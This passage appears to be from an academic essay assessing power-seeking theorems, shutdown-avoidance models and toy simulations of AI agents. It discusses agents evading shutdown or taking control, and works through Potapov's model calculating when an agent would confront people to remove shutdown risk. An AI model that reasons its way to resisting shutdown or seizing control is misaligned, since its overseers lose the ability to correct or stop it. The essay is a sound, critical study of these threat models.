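The share that avoids shutdown is the same in every row, while the share that takes control ranges from 5% to 90%. A defender of the wider conclusion could reply that an agent in control could also enter all the rooms that evading leads to. For a patient agent, taking control would then be at least as good as evading under every goal. This resembles the case of near-absolute power, where Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more. But an agent in control can no longer reach a future in which people never lost control. The objection to counting rearranged rewards also applies to counting how many goals give weight to such a future.

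The charge of premise shifting seems fair against anyone who cites the shutdown result as evidence that AI will take over, but it is less fair against the 2021 paper, which labels that step a conjecture. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that they still lack a formal account of whether, when or why an agent that seeks POWER would take power from others.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, keeps the qualifier "under certain structural conditions" when stating that optimal policies tend to gain power. Potapov says that the theorems and related arguments "help justify treating confrontation as a live possibility". This conclusion is weak enough to be reasonable, though the theorems don't cover confrontation with people.

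Potapov's main argument uses another small MDP, by Saklakov. At each step, people may shut the agent down with probability p. The agent can confront them, which removes that risk for good but involves a one-time loss of C in reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step while it runs and γ is 0.99. If p is 1%, we calculate that accepting the risk is worth about 50 and running without it is worth 100, so the agent should confront people if C is below about 50. If p is 0.1%, accepting the risk is worth about 91, so the agent should confront people only if C is below about 9.

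Potapov argues that p would fall for an agent able to build its own industry in space, and that C would be high early on, while the agent still depended on Earth. Both favour cooperation, at least at first. The model clarifies the disagreement by reducing it to a few numbers, but someone still has to estimate them, and counting reward functions would not help.

### Is a simulation an experiment?

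In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that programs that estimate a quantity by drawing random samples work by inference, deriving their conclusions from assumptions the programmer built in. The random draws can make such a program look like an experiment, but an experiment can bring in new information from the system under study.

Harris and Suo's run on the 3×3 grid fits this account well. It assumes the nine cells, the permitted moves, the uniform rewards and the discount factor. These fix the POWER of every cell, so we could also calculate it by hand. More draws would make the program's estimate more precise, but they could not show whether any AI system has goals that resemble uniform draws. On this account, the results are not experimental evidence about real agents.

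An inference can still be informative. For example, nobody had worked out beforehand that a far-sighted agent would gain from being able to trap another agent in a particular corridor of the maze.

Training runs are harder to classify as experiments or simulations. When Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow agents in the off-switch gridworld, they ran the learning algorithm they wanted to study rather than a model of it, so the run seems close enough to an experiment on Rainbow. It becomes a simulation when someone uses the grid to represent a data centre and the agent to represent a future AI system.

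Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2018), in *Understanding (with) Toy Models*, divide toy models, which are extremely simple and idealised, into those that belong to a well-confirmed theory and those that stand alone. A model of the Sun with a single planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so it can help us understand how a planet actually moves. A model that stands alone may only help us understand how something could happen.

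The corridor run is of the second kind. It rests on the theory of MDPs, but that theory is mathematics. We have no well-confirmed theory of which goals AI systems acquire or how those goals depend on people's positions, and the run assumes answers to both. It shows one way agents with unrelated goals could come into conflict without either wanting to harm the other. Harris and Suo claim about this much when they describe their results as existence proofs.

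In reply to a commenter, Harris explained that Agent A would rather keep its own options open than block the corridor. A values being able to trap H, but someone who saw only the heat map, with its colours stretched to fit the range of values, could easily conclude that A actually traps H.

### The case for pictures

Pictures also make it easier to find mistakes. The proofs of Turner and colleagues fill a long appendix that few readers will check, but many more can trace the arrows in the left–right diagram and see that the right side offers everything the left side does. This verifies only one instance of the theorem, but it shows what the theorem is about. A reader who compared the diagram with Pierucci and colleagues' sentence would notice at once that the diagram contains no hacking, resources or people.

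Small examples also help critics. Thorstad omits Corollary 6.14 because it would make the paper's mathematics too demanding, but the Dreamland objection requires only one change to the diagram. Readers who can't follow the proof can still judge whether a hundred ways of counting sheep should matter.

One commenter thanked Harris and Suo because "concrete proposals and numerical experiments move the discourse around these concepts forward", and then raised several problems with their concept of power. The commenter asked whether babies wouldn't have more power than adults if power means having options, since every decision in life closes some off.

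Harris agreed and suggested adding a state for death that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. A simple version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the agent can choose between two cells at every step until it dies. With uniform rewards and n steps left to live, its POWER is 2/3 − γⁿ/6. At γ = 0.9, that is 0.65 with twenty steps left, 0.57 with five and 0.52 with one.

The baby therefore has more POWER, although most people would not call a newborn powerful. The formula gives this result because it assumes the agent already knows the best policy for every goal. The version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge would suit babies better.

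The same commenter asked about an AI system good only at making paperclips. Harris predicted that such a system would first gain POWER and then give it up as it committed to making paperclips, and proposed plotting POWER along agents' paths. The five-state one-way street already provides one such plot, in which POWER only falls because each step rules out a state where the agent could have stopped. The predicted rise therefore depends on the environment.
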